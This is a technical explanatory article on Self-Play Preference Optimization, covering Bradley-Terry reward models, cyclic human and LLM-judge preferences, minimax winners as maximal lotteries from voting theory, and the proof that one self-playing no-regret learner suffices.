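# Single-policy minimaximalist self-play for preference-based reinforcement learning

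## Learning from comparisons, and why one score may not be enough

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) trains a computer agent from comparisons, which are judgments about which of two attempts at a task went better. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper's minimalist claim is that SPO needs neither a learned scoring function (a reward model) nor a second agent to train against. Its maximalist claim is that SPO provably handles preferences that form cycles, vary from one judgment to the next or depend on the whole history of an attempt, and that it avoids the errors that build up when an agent learns only from a fixed set of old examples. SPPO, a later method for language models, is a different algorithm whose name expands to the same words. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity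 Meets Cyclicity*, list the two separately among methods that train directly on preferences.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes a state and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. For a walking robot, the states are joint positions and the actions are motor commands. For a language model, the policy picks the next piece of text given everything so far, and a trajectory is one complete response. The reward is a number that measures how good a step or a whole trajectory was, and training shifts the policy towards trajectories with higher reward.

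Somebody has to supply that number. In a video game it can be the score, but nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is or how natural a walk looks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people are much better at recognising good behaviour than at specifying it. Most also find it easier to choose between two attempts than to mark each out of ten. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this, usually in two steps.

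The first step turns comparisons into scores. Raters see two responses A and B to the same prompt and pick one. A reward model r, usually a neural network, gives each response a score of its own, and the Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices. Writing w(A, B) for the probability that a rater prefers A to B,

w(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all recorded pairs.

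The second step forgets the raters and optimises the scores. The policy changes so as to maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

average of r − (1/β) × KL(new policy, starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. With no other constraint, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β·r) and rescales, so small errors in the scores can change the policy a lot. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in score, then at β = 50 the policy makes the higher-scoring one about 148 times as likely as the other.

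### A preference function, and a cycle that no score can fit

SPO starts from a more general object. Swamy and colleagues assume only a preference function P, which takes two trajectories and returns a number between −1 and 1. It is the win probability on a different scale:

P(A, B) = 2·w(A, B) − 1.

If raters always choose A, P(A, B) is 1. If they split evenly it is 0, and if they choose A three times in four it is 0.5. P is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping the two trajectories flips the sign, P(A, B) = −P(B, A), so any trajectory ties with itself. For two policies, P is the average result over many comparisons between a trajectory drawn from one and a trajectory drawn from the other. In practice, P can be a person, a network that reads both trajectories together and predicts the choice, or a language model prompted to say which of two texts is better.

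Any set of scores yields a preference function through the Bradley-Terry formula, but some preference functions can't be produced by any set of scores. Suppose raters mostly prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are called intransitive, or cyclic. To reproduce them, the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two inequalities imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. More data or a larger network does not help, because no three numbers satisfy all three inequalities.

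Bradley-Terry scores can also fail without a cycle, and much of the recent evidence depends on the difference between these two kinds of failure. The formula sets the log odds of preferring one option to another equal to the difference between their scores, so odds multiply along a chain. If 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds are 1.5 each time, so the odds of A against C must be 2.25, which means 69% must prefer A to C. If only 60% do, the formula is wrong even though the majorities still give the order A, B, C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that Bradley-Terry scores fit a set of comparisons if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every closed loop. Cycles violate this condition, but so do many sets of comparisons with a clear ranking.

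### Games and regret

Without scores, "best" no longer has an obvious meaning, so SPO takes a definition from game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who always shows rock loses to anyone who notices, while a player who shows each sign a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent. Comparisons between trajectories can also be treated as a zero-sum game. Two players each submit a policy, a rater compares one trajectory from each, and the first player receives P while the second receives −P. With the cycle above and unanimous raters, the payoffs are the same as in rock-paper-scissors. SPO looks for a minimax winner, which is a policy that no rival beats on average.

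Learning such a policy requires a way to measure how well a learner does when its opponents keep changing, and the usual measure is regret. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an option and then sees the losses. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had by playing the best single option in every round. Suppose that over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors the opponents showed paper 50 times, scissors 30 times and rock 20 times. Always playing scissors would have won 50 rounds and lost 20, for a net gain of 30. A learner that broke even therefore has a regret of 30, or 0.3 per round. An algorithm is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. When two such algorithms play a zero-sum game against each other, their average play approaches an equilibrium, and researchers had long used this to compute minimax winners.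 Swamy and colleagues showed that one algorithm is enough.

### Cycles in the choices of single people

This added machinery is useful only if preferences do cycle. Swamy and colleagues say that preferences often cycle when many people's judgments are pooled, and for individuals they cite a classic experiment from Tversky (1969), *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky drew up five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance, the last paid $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance, and the other three were evenly spaced between them. The cards showed the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize but between the two extremes by the chance of winning. They would then prefer each gamble to the next one in the series, yet prefer the last to the first.

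Eighteen Harvard students took a screening test, and the eight whose answers showed this tendency came back for five weekly sessions, in which they judged every pair 20 times. Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. The first student chose each gamble over the next one in the chain at least 75% of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15% of the time. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive. Tversky wanted to find out whether experiments can produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. The experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general.

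In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that a cycle in a person's total choices need not mean that their preferences are cyclic at any one time. They give the example of an academic adviser who always meets a student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places changes from ABC to BCA to CAB. Each day's ranking is consistent, but over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

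A mixture of orders cannot produce just any totals, however. It must satisfy the triangle inequality

w(A, B) + w(B, C) − w(A, C) ≤ 1

for every three options, and Regenwetter and colleagues tested data against that. Only one of Tversky's eight students violated it significantly. The first student broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, but so slightly that chance could easily account for it (p = 0.34). They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, no screening, and two further sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. A simulation suggested that the test would have caught about three quarters of arbitrary violations, so weak statistics do not explain the result.

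The dispute has continued. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, comparing two models that allow cycles. In one, people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance. The other includes Tversky's own account, in which people disregard small differences in chance and go by the prize. One of these models, in a form that predicts cyclic majority choices, fitted best for two thirds of the participants about whom predictions were possible. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of these studies had found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of the participants. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around a paradox in which the first lottery usually pays more than the second, the second more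 than the third, and the third more than the first. With some of these, cycles were the most common pattern of choice. It is probably fair to say that some people cycle reliably on options designed to produce cycles, and that cycles in ordinary individual choice are hard to tell from changes of mind.

The psychological question matters less for SPO than it may seem, because P records only how often one trajectory beats another. If the adviser were the rater, P would be cyclic and no scores would fit it, however orderly her thinking. But when preferences come from a mixture of consistent rankings, the triangle inequality limits how strong a cycle can be. Since w(C, A) = 1 − w(A, C), the three win rates around a cycle add up to at most 2. If they are equal, each is at most 2/3 and P is at most 1/3. Such a mixture therefore cannot produce a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which raters are unanimous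 on every comparison.

### Cycles in groups

The same arithmetic applies to a population, with people in place of days. Suppose three voters rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proves that majority votes among people with strict, transitive rankings can produce any pattern of pairwise preferences. Swamy and colleagues cite May's *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) for the claim that pooled preferences are unlikely to be transitive. May, however, writes about individuals, and expects circular preferences when one person judges by many criteria. The two cases have the same structure if each criterion is treated as a voter.

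Proving that preference cycles can occur doesn't establish how often they do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if every rater's ranking is a random shuffle, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. But raters who share any standards don't rank at random. They agree, for example, that a correct answer beats a wrong one, and each such agreement rules out some cycles, so the actual frequency has to be measured.

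### What recent measurements found

The largest body of human comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better reply. Xing analysed such votes and found that the log odds, summed around loops of models, differ from zero by more than sampling noise can explain, so a single Bradley-Terry score per model cannot account for the votes. This does not show that majority preferences form cycles. Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences easily and overlook others, which makes some pairs look closer than they are. In one example Xing constructed, the majority favours the better item in every pair, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank the second-best item first.

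*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that much of the misfit is in votes between related models. Votes between two versions of one model are as lopsided as the formula would predict if their score gap were 37% larger. For instance, Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, which then decide the vote. Bakshi and colleagues also fitted statistical models that allow cycles, and these predicted unseen votes almost no better than plain scores did. That is the strongest evidence here against the idea that cycles are a large part of human preference data.

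Arena votes leave an important gap in this evidence because they rate a model across all the prompts that visitors type, whereas a reward model or SPO has to compare responses to a single prompt. Cycles that run in different directions on different prompts would cancel in the totals. Bakshi and colleagues decline to extend their result to reward models.

Even when preferences contain cycles, there may still be a single best option. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined a selection of models from an early Arena data set and found that they could not be ranked in a single order, yet GPT-4 beat each of the others head to head. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, and someone who only wants the best model can ignore the cycles among the rest.

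Language models now do much of the judging that people used to do, and their cycles are easier to count because a model can be run on the same answers repeatedly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, and in half of those where the first two verdicts form a chain. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that cycles are common, differ between models and tasks, and get worse with weaker judges. Stronger models have since replaced all three that *LFQA-HP-1M* tested, so current judges may have lower rates.

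Some of these cycles could be slips between answers of nearly equal quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests that explanation. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items, in four wordings and both orders, on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope lasts longer, and which person a runaway car should hit. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, any single ranking with independent noise requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Nearly every combination of model and task violated this requirement by more than noise allows, and the violations persisted with wording and order fixed. A violation doesn't have to be a cycle. For example, A could beat B 70% of the time, B beat C 70% of the time, and A beat C only 60% of the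 time. But the study also found cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, strongly, the old woman rather than the athlete.

As in the adviser example, the proposed explanation is that a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and drew one each time it answered. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, describing the answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B, between two and three for humans, and just one for Gemma 4 31B. For jokes, Gemma's answers took about three. The amount of disorder therefore depends on both the judge and the question, and a designer who plans to train against a particular judge would do well to measure it first.

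*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives one estimate of the harm from ignoring cycles. It compared two ways of ranking 20 language models with a model as judge. The AlpacaEval leaderboard compares every model with one fixed opponent, which is safe only if preferences are transitive. A round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, raised the rank correlation with human votes from 95.0% to 96.4% once both methods corrected for answer length, a real but small gain. But ranking whole models is an easier case than training, because the models differ widely in quality and don't change while the judge compares them. A policy in training generates its own candidates, which resemble one another more closely than models on a leaderboard do. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are ubiquitous among nearly equal options. Regenwetter and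 colleagues caution that small samples are also most likely to produce spurious cycles when choices are close to fifty-fifty.

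## The minimax winner as the goal of learning

When preferences are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, every option may lose to another, but a random mixture of options can still be unbeaten. SPO is designed to find the minimax winner, which is a mixture of this kind.

### Definition and existence

Take a finite list of options, which may be trajectories or whole policies, and let P also stand for the table whose entry in row x and column y is P(x, y). In the zero-sum game between two policies, one player picks a row with probabilities p, and the other picks a column with probabilities q. The first player's average payoff is

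p·P·q = sum over all x and y of p(x) × P(x, y) × q(y).

A minimax winner is a p that makes the worst case as good as possible, so it maximises

min over q of p·P·q.

Game theorists call this a max-min strategy. It allows for an opponent who knows the probabilities, though not the result of the draw.

The highest payoff the first player can guarantee is exactly 0. The opponent can copy any p the first player chooses, and by antisymmetry two copies tie on average (p·P·p = 0), so no p guarantees more than 0. For the same reason, no q can hold every opponent below 0. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem states that in any finite zero-sum game, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. The first of these values is at most 0 and the second is at least 0, so both are 0. Some p therefore satisfies p·P·q ≥ 0 for every q,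 and that p is a minimax winner.

A candidate only needs to be tested against rivals that always play one option, because every other rival is an average of these. A value of zero corresponds to a win probability of one half, so a minimax winner has at least an even chance against every rival. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) gives the result in this form, under the name "Condorcet game".

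The same strategy is optimal for both players. If p·P·q ≥ 0 for every q, then q·P·p ≤ 0 by antisymmetry, so a second player who uses p holds every opponent to zero or less. Swamy and colleagues prove this differently, by showing that the two players in an equilibrium can always trade strategies, so each strategy is also in equilibrium with itself. SPO needs only one player because of this symmetry.

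A minimax winner also ties with every option it selects with positive probability. Its average payoff against itself is 0, and none of the payoffs in that average is negative, so each must be 0.

A robot or a language model has infinitely many possible policies, so the finite theorem does not cover them. Swamy and colleagues instead use Sion's 1958 extension of the theorem. They assume that the set of policies is compact and convex, which roughly means that it contains its own limits and every average of its members. Convexity also lets them replace a distribution over policies with a single stochastic policy that produces each trajectory with the same overall probability.

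### Two worked examples

Suppose A beats B by a margin c, B beats C by a margin a, and C beats A by a margin b, with all three margins positive:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | c | −b |
| **B** | −c | 0 | a |
| **C** | b | −a | 0 |

The minimax winner plays A, B and C in the proportions a : b : c. To check this, multiply the weights into each column:

- against A: a·0 + b·(−c) + c·b = 0
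- against B: a·c + b·0 + c·(−a) = 0
- against C: a·(−b) + b·a + c·0 = 0

The mixture ties with all three options, so no option or mixture of them beats it. It is also the only minimax winner. Any other minimax winner would have a payoff of at least 0 against each of A, B and C. The average of those payoffs, weighted by a, b and c, is its payoff against the first mixture, which is 0 because the first mixture ties with everything. All three payoffs would then be 0, and solving those equations gives a : b : c again.

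Each option's weight is thus proportional to the margin between the other two. Swamy and colleagues use a case in which A beats B by 0.4 (70% of comparisons), while B always beats C and C always beats A. The weights are 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6. If A improves until it always beats B, the weights become a third each. A's share falls from 42% to 33% although its record is better than before, so the weights in a minimax winner don't measure quality. A's share falls because a rival that always plays A would now beat the Bs in the mixture more often, and only a larger share of C can offset that.

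The paper's main example has four options, and each comparison scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Both A and D beat B, but C does not. An equal mixture of A, C and D averages 0 against each of those three, with one win, one loss and one tie. Against B, it averages 2/3 if C ties with B and 1/3 if C loses. No option therefore averages above 0 against the mixture.

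### Condorcet, Copeland and Borda winners

If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only minimax winner, because any mixture that sometimes plays another option loses on average to a rival that always plays the Condorcet winner. Preferences that come from scores have a Condorcet winner whenever one option scores higher than all the others. If the learner can pick options directly, the minimax winner is then that highest-scoring option, so using the minimax winner as the goal changes the answer only when scores don't fit the preferences.

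Two older rules also return an answer when no Condorcet winner exists. Copeland's rule picks the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons. Borda's rule picks the option with the highest average win rate, so the size of each win counts. Swamy and colleagues contrast the minimax winner with what they call the Copeland winner, and they describe it in words as the option that beats the largest number of others. But their formula selects the policy π with the largest sum

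P(π, π′) over all policies π′,

which is Borda's rule. Copeland's rule would add up only the signs of these numbers.

When every P is 1, 0 or −1, the two rules agree, and in the four-option example both produce a tie between A and D. With graded preferences they can differ. In the cycle with margins 1, 1 and 0.4, each option wins exactly one comparison, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. The row sums are −0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, so B is the only Borda winner. The paper, however, calls B the "unique Copeland winner". It also uses that term elsewhere for a policy that beats every other by a clear margin, which is a Condorcet winner.

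For the comparison with reward models, the slip is mostly one of naming. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, report that the objectives used to train reward models implicitly act as voting rules, most notably Borda's. The row sum is therefore a sensible stand-in for what a reward model favours. But the paper also claims that the minimax winner strictly generalises the Copeland winner, and that is true only of the Condorcet winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, constructed a table that shows why:

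| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 |
| **2** | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| **3** | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| **4** | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **5** | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The minimax winner is an equal mixture of options 1, 2 and 3, which ties with each of those options and narrowly beats both 4 and 5. It gives no weight to option 4, even though option 4 wins three comparisons, more than any other option, and has the best chance, 54%, against an opponent drawn at random from all five.

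### From Kreweras to SPO

The French mathematician Kreweras proposed the idea at seminars in the early 1960s and published it in 1965. His version used only the direction of each majority, not its size, so it would give each option in the weighted cycle a probability of one third. Fishburn independently proposed a more general version in 1984 that allows any odd function of the margins, including Kreweras's rule and the plain margins that SPO uses. Voting theorists call the resulting mixtures maximal lotteries. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have since rediscovered them or close variants.

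Dudík and colleagues brought the notion into machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner". They studied web search, where a user's clicks on a blend of two rankings indicate which one the user prefers. Earlier algorithms for such problems mostly assumed a Condorcet winner. But when Dudík and colleagues drew sets of ranking methods from a collection of 136 and simulated the clicks of users looking for general information, the chance that a set contained a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the set grew. They also extended the definition from single actions to policies, by averaging P over the situations two policies might face. In 2023 Wang, Liu and Jin made the von Neumann winner the goal of reinforcement learning from arbitrary preferences, and reduced the problem to one with several learning agents.

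Swamy and colleagues preferred the name "minimax winner" because of its older roots in voting theory. The name can be confusing, because voting theorists also use "minimax" for the Simpson-Kramer rule, which involves no randomness and picks the single option whose worst defeat is mildest. In the cycle with margins 1, 1 and 0.4, that option is B.

### The consistency properties

Brandl and colleagues asked how a voting rule should respond when the set of voters or the set of options changes. Population-consistency requires that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because a lottery with no negative payoff in either group's table has none in any weighted average of the two. Swamy and colleagues point out that this matters for reusing or combining preference data sets.

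The other condition, composition-consistency, concerns near-copies. Adding a second rock to rock-paper-scissors makes paper the only winner under both Copeland's rule and Borda's, because paper now beats two options, even though the new rock is just a copy. The minimax winner still gives a third of the probability to paper, a third to scissors and a third to the two rocks together. Composition-consistency requires this stability for any group of options that every voter ranks next to one another. It also requires the rule to divide the group's share as it would if those were the only options, so if most voters prefer one rock to the other, the better rock gets the full third. A language model can word the same answer in thousands of ways, and without this property the number of paraphrases could decide which answer wins.

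If ties are rare, no rule that only names winning options satisfies both conditions. Once lotteries are allowed, the maximal lottery is the only rule that does. Brandl and colleagues present this as one way to settle an eighteenth-century dispute. Population-consistency is the defining property of scoring rules such as Borda's, while Condorcet insisted that an option that beats all others should win. Maximal lotteries meet both demands, which no deterministic rule can do.

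Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extend the theorem to elections with a finite number of voters and show that it needs both conditions. Random dictatorship, which draws one voter and adopts that voter's favourite, is population-consistent but not composition-consistent. One of Fishburn's variants, which cubes the margins before solving the game, is composition-consistent but not population-consistent. The theorem also needs an unlimited supply of possible options, since other rules can satisfy both conditions when the supply is fixed and finite. The uniqueness proof covers only voters who rank the options, but Brandl and colleagues note that maximal lotteries still satisfy both conditions when individual preferences are intransitive, which is the case that matters for SPO.

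*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) proves that under maximal lotteries, no voter does better by staying away. No deterministic rule that always elects the Condorcet winner has this property. However, *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) shows that maximal lotteries are not fully strategyproof, so a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

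### The case for maximal lotteries in AI training

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that language model training needs these properties. They treat people as voters and possible responses as candidates, and count SPO among the methods that approximate a maximal lottery. In their leading example, two of five people rank three colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, and blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red beats green unanimously, so red's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for blue, and Borda's rule picks red. If green, which nobody ranks first, were removed, Borda's rule would pick blue.

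They then tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, with a single prompt that asked for its favourite colour. Training with a reward model made it answer red almost every time, and training with SPO made it answer blue. When they removed green, both methods produced blue. When three groups of equal size had cyclic preferences, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time, while the run with a reward model ended up producing only green. The experiment confirms that the methods follow different voting rules, but the learning problem was very easy because there were only three possible answers and SPO received the exact share of votes for each pair.

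The claim about irrelevant options needs a qualification. Blue stays on top because it is a Condorcet winner with or without green. But in the weighted cycle, A is certain to win when A and B are the only options. Adding C lowers A's probability to 5/12 and raises B's from 0 to 5/12, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Maximal lotteries satisfy independence in the sense that adding C doesn't change the collective comparison between A and B, but it can still change the probability of choosing each.

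Maura-Rivero and colleagues also draw on Arrow's 1950 theorem that, with three or more options, no deterministic rule can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid a dictator. They cite a later proof that maximal lotteries alone satisfy versions of these conditions when outcomes can be random. That proof assumes that each person compares lotteries in a continuous, convex and symmetric way. Whether maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's result therefore depends partly on how people compare lotteries, and nobody has shown that raters of language models meet the assumptions.

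### Objections to the goal

A minimax winner usually has to randomise when there is no Condorcet winner, and its guarantee holds only before an option is drawn. If every rater has the same cyclic preferences, then whichever option is drawn, they would all have preferred a particular other one. Brandl and colleagues concede that a lottery for the US presidency would be highly controversial, but think it more acceptable when a small group votes repeatedly on where to meet, because luck evens out over many draws. A language model that answers millions of prompts is closer to the second case, and it samples its responses at random anyway. This averaging is less reassuring for a user who asks an important question only once.

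The minimax winner often randomizes over only a few options. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections have a Condorcet winner. They also cite simulations with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries mixed fewer than four on average. Dudík and colleagues computed more than a million winners from their search data. The vast majority used one or three options, and none used more than five. Over 99.9% of the mixtures included at least one Copeland winner, so tables like their five-option example seem to be rare.

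A prompt has a vast number of possible responses, so a single response that beats all others is unlikely. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that it is enough to choose only from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat everything outside it. A minimax winner always does this, because if it put any probability outside the set, it would lose on average to a version of itself that moved all of that probability inside. This helps only if the set is small, and with enough cycles in the preferences, the set can include almost every response.

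Comparisons also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the colour example, suppose the three fans of blue value blue at 10, red at 9 and green at 0, while the other two people value red at 10, green at 5 and blue at 0. Red then has the higher total, 47 to 30. If the three instead value red at 1, and the other two value green at 9 and blue at 8, blue leads by 46 to 23. The rankings are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell them apart. Maximal lotteries choose blue both times, and Borda's rule chooses red. This weakens the argument from majority rule, since the majority's choice may be a bad outcome overall, but it does not favour Borda's rule either.

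The minimax winner protects against the worst rival but can do worse than other options against ordinary ones. In the five-option table, it beats a randomly drawn opponent 50.5% of the time, compared with 54% for option 4. Someone who knows which alternatives a system will face, and expects them to stay the same, might reasonably prefer option 4, but the minimax winner is a better choice when competitors can adapt.

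The most serious objection is probably that the guarantee is an average over people. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) includes an example with 900 voters in which one option wins with certainty although 300 of them rank it last. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome can also be sensitive to who votes. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 0.6. Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, all by the same margin. If the English share of the votes, α, is below one half, the pooled votes also form a cycle, and the formula above gives models 1, 2 and 3 weights in the proportions 1 : 1 − 2α : 1.

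When English speakers make up 49% of the population, the minimax winner gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 49.5% each. At 51%, model 1 is a Condorcet winner and gets all the probability, even though Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to it 80% of the time. The shift has little effect on the average guarantee, since the old mixture would still win 49.4% of comparisons against model 1, but it abruptly changes which group gets a model that it likes.

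Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case win rate over a range of plausible populations. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust version spread its weight over four models and did better for the worst-served language group. Saha and Ziebart set a stricter goal, a policy that improves outcomes for every user instead of the average user. Both proposals require data on which group or user each comparison came from, and the pooled P that SPO trains on does not include it.

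## Why one player is enough

A learner has to find the minimax winner from comparisons, without seeing the full table P. Two no-regret learners can do this by playing each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that the second is redundant because it would do exactly what the first does.

### Two learners that spar

The simplest version of the task is the dueling bandit problem, named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A learner has K options, picks two of them in each round, and sees which one wins. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual way to score such a learner. If the best option is i* and the learner picks i and j, its regret for that round is

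½ × [(w(i*, i) − ½) + (w(i*, j) − ½)].

The regret is zero when the learner pairs the best option with itself. The formula presupposes that a best option exists.

In *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2018, first presented in 2014), Ailon, Karnin and Joachims wanted to reuse the many algorithms for ordinary bandits, where each pick returns a number. In their method, sparring, one such algorithm picks the left option and another picks the right one. A user chooses between the two options, and the algorithm that picked the winner receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Sparring had lower regret than four other methods in all 16 simulated settings, each with six options.

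Ailon and colleagues could not prove that sparring works, however. Ordinary bandit algorithms usually assume that each option has a fixed average reward. In sparring, the reward for picking an option depends on what the other algorithm picks, and that keeps changing. They feared that in some settings the two algorithms might keep each other stuck in a poor state. For a method they could prove works, they fixed the opponent's strategy within each phase. A single algorithm learns against an opponent that draws at random from the options that algorithm picked in the previous phase, and each phase is twice as long as the last. This is already a delayed form of self-play. But the proof assumes that every option has a hidden value and that the chance of winning rises linearly with the difference in value, which rules out cycles.

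Dudík and colleagues removed that assumption by choosing different learners. Their method runs two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm whose regret stays low even if an adversary sets the rewards. One copy receives the result r of each comparison and the other receives −r. With K actions and N policies, the average of one copy's policies after m rounds is a minimax winner up to an error of order

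√(K × ln(N/δ) / m),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Preferences may be cyclic, but the method stores a weight for every policy, so it is impractical when there are very many.

Neural networks can represent far more policies than any such list, but training two of them against each other is notoriously unstable. Swamy and colleagues suggest this is one reason dueling methods have rarely been used in practice. Another is that two copies of a large model may not fit in memory.

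### An earlier method with one learner

*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2017) had already replaced the sparring partners with a single learner. Its algorithm, SelfSparring, counts the wins and losses of each option. To pick an option, it draws a random estimate of each one's quality and takes the option with the highest estimate. The estimates are centred near each option's win rate so far and vary more for options with fewer comparisons. The algorithm picks two or more options this way from the same counts, compares them, and adds the results to the counts. In simulations with 16 options, compared four at a time, it had much lower regret than a version of sparring with four separate learners.

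The guarantee for SelfSparring requires the options to have a single order from best to worst. It also requires a condition called approximate linearity: whenever A ranks above B and B above C,

w(A, C) − w(B, C) ≥ γ × (w(A, B) − ½)

for some fixed γ > 0. In words, if A beats B, then A must also do better than B against C, by at least a fixed fraction of its lead over B. Under these conditions the regret eventually grows no faster than K × ln T divided by the gap between the best two options, but Sui and colleagues give no bound for any particular number of rounds. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, so the guarantee does not cover it.

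### The theorem and its two proofs

SPO needs neither condition. Let p_t be the learner's policy in round t, which may be a random mixture. SPO assigns every policy x the loss

ℓ_t(x) = −P(x, p_t),

so x has a low loss if it beats the policy that the learner is using at the time. A no-regret algorithm takes all the losses so far and chooses p_(t+1). If its regret after T rounds is at most Reg(T), the theorem states that the average policy p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_T)/T is a minimax winner up to an error of 2·Reg(T)/T. The error is the two-sided gap

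max over x of P(x, p̄) − min over y of P(p̄, y),

which is zero exactly when p̄ is a minimax winner.

The proof by Swamy and colleagues begins with two learners that run the same algorithm from the same starting policy. Call their policies p_t and q_t. The loss of x for the p-learner is −P(x, q_t). The q-learner wants the opposite result, so the loss of x for it is P(p_t, x). Now suppose that the two policies are equal in round t. Antisymmetry gives

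P(p_t, x) = −P(x, p_t) = −P(x, q_t),

so both learners face the same loss for every x. The same algorithm with the same history of losses makes the same next choice, and therefore p_(t+1) = q_(t+1). Since the two start out equal, they never diverge, and a single learner can play both parts. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the two copies share them.

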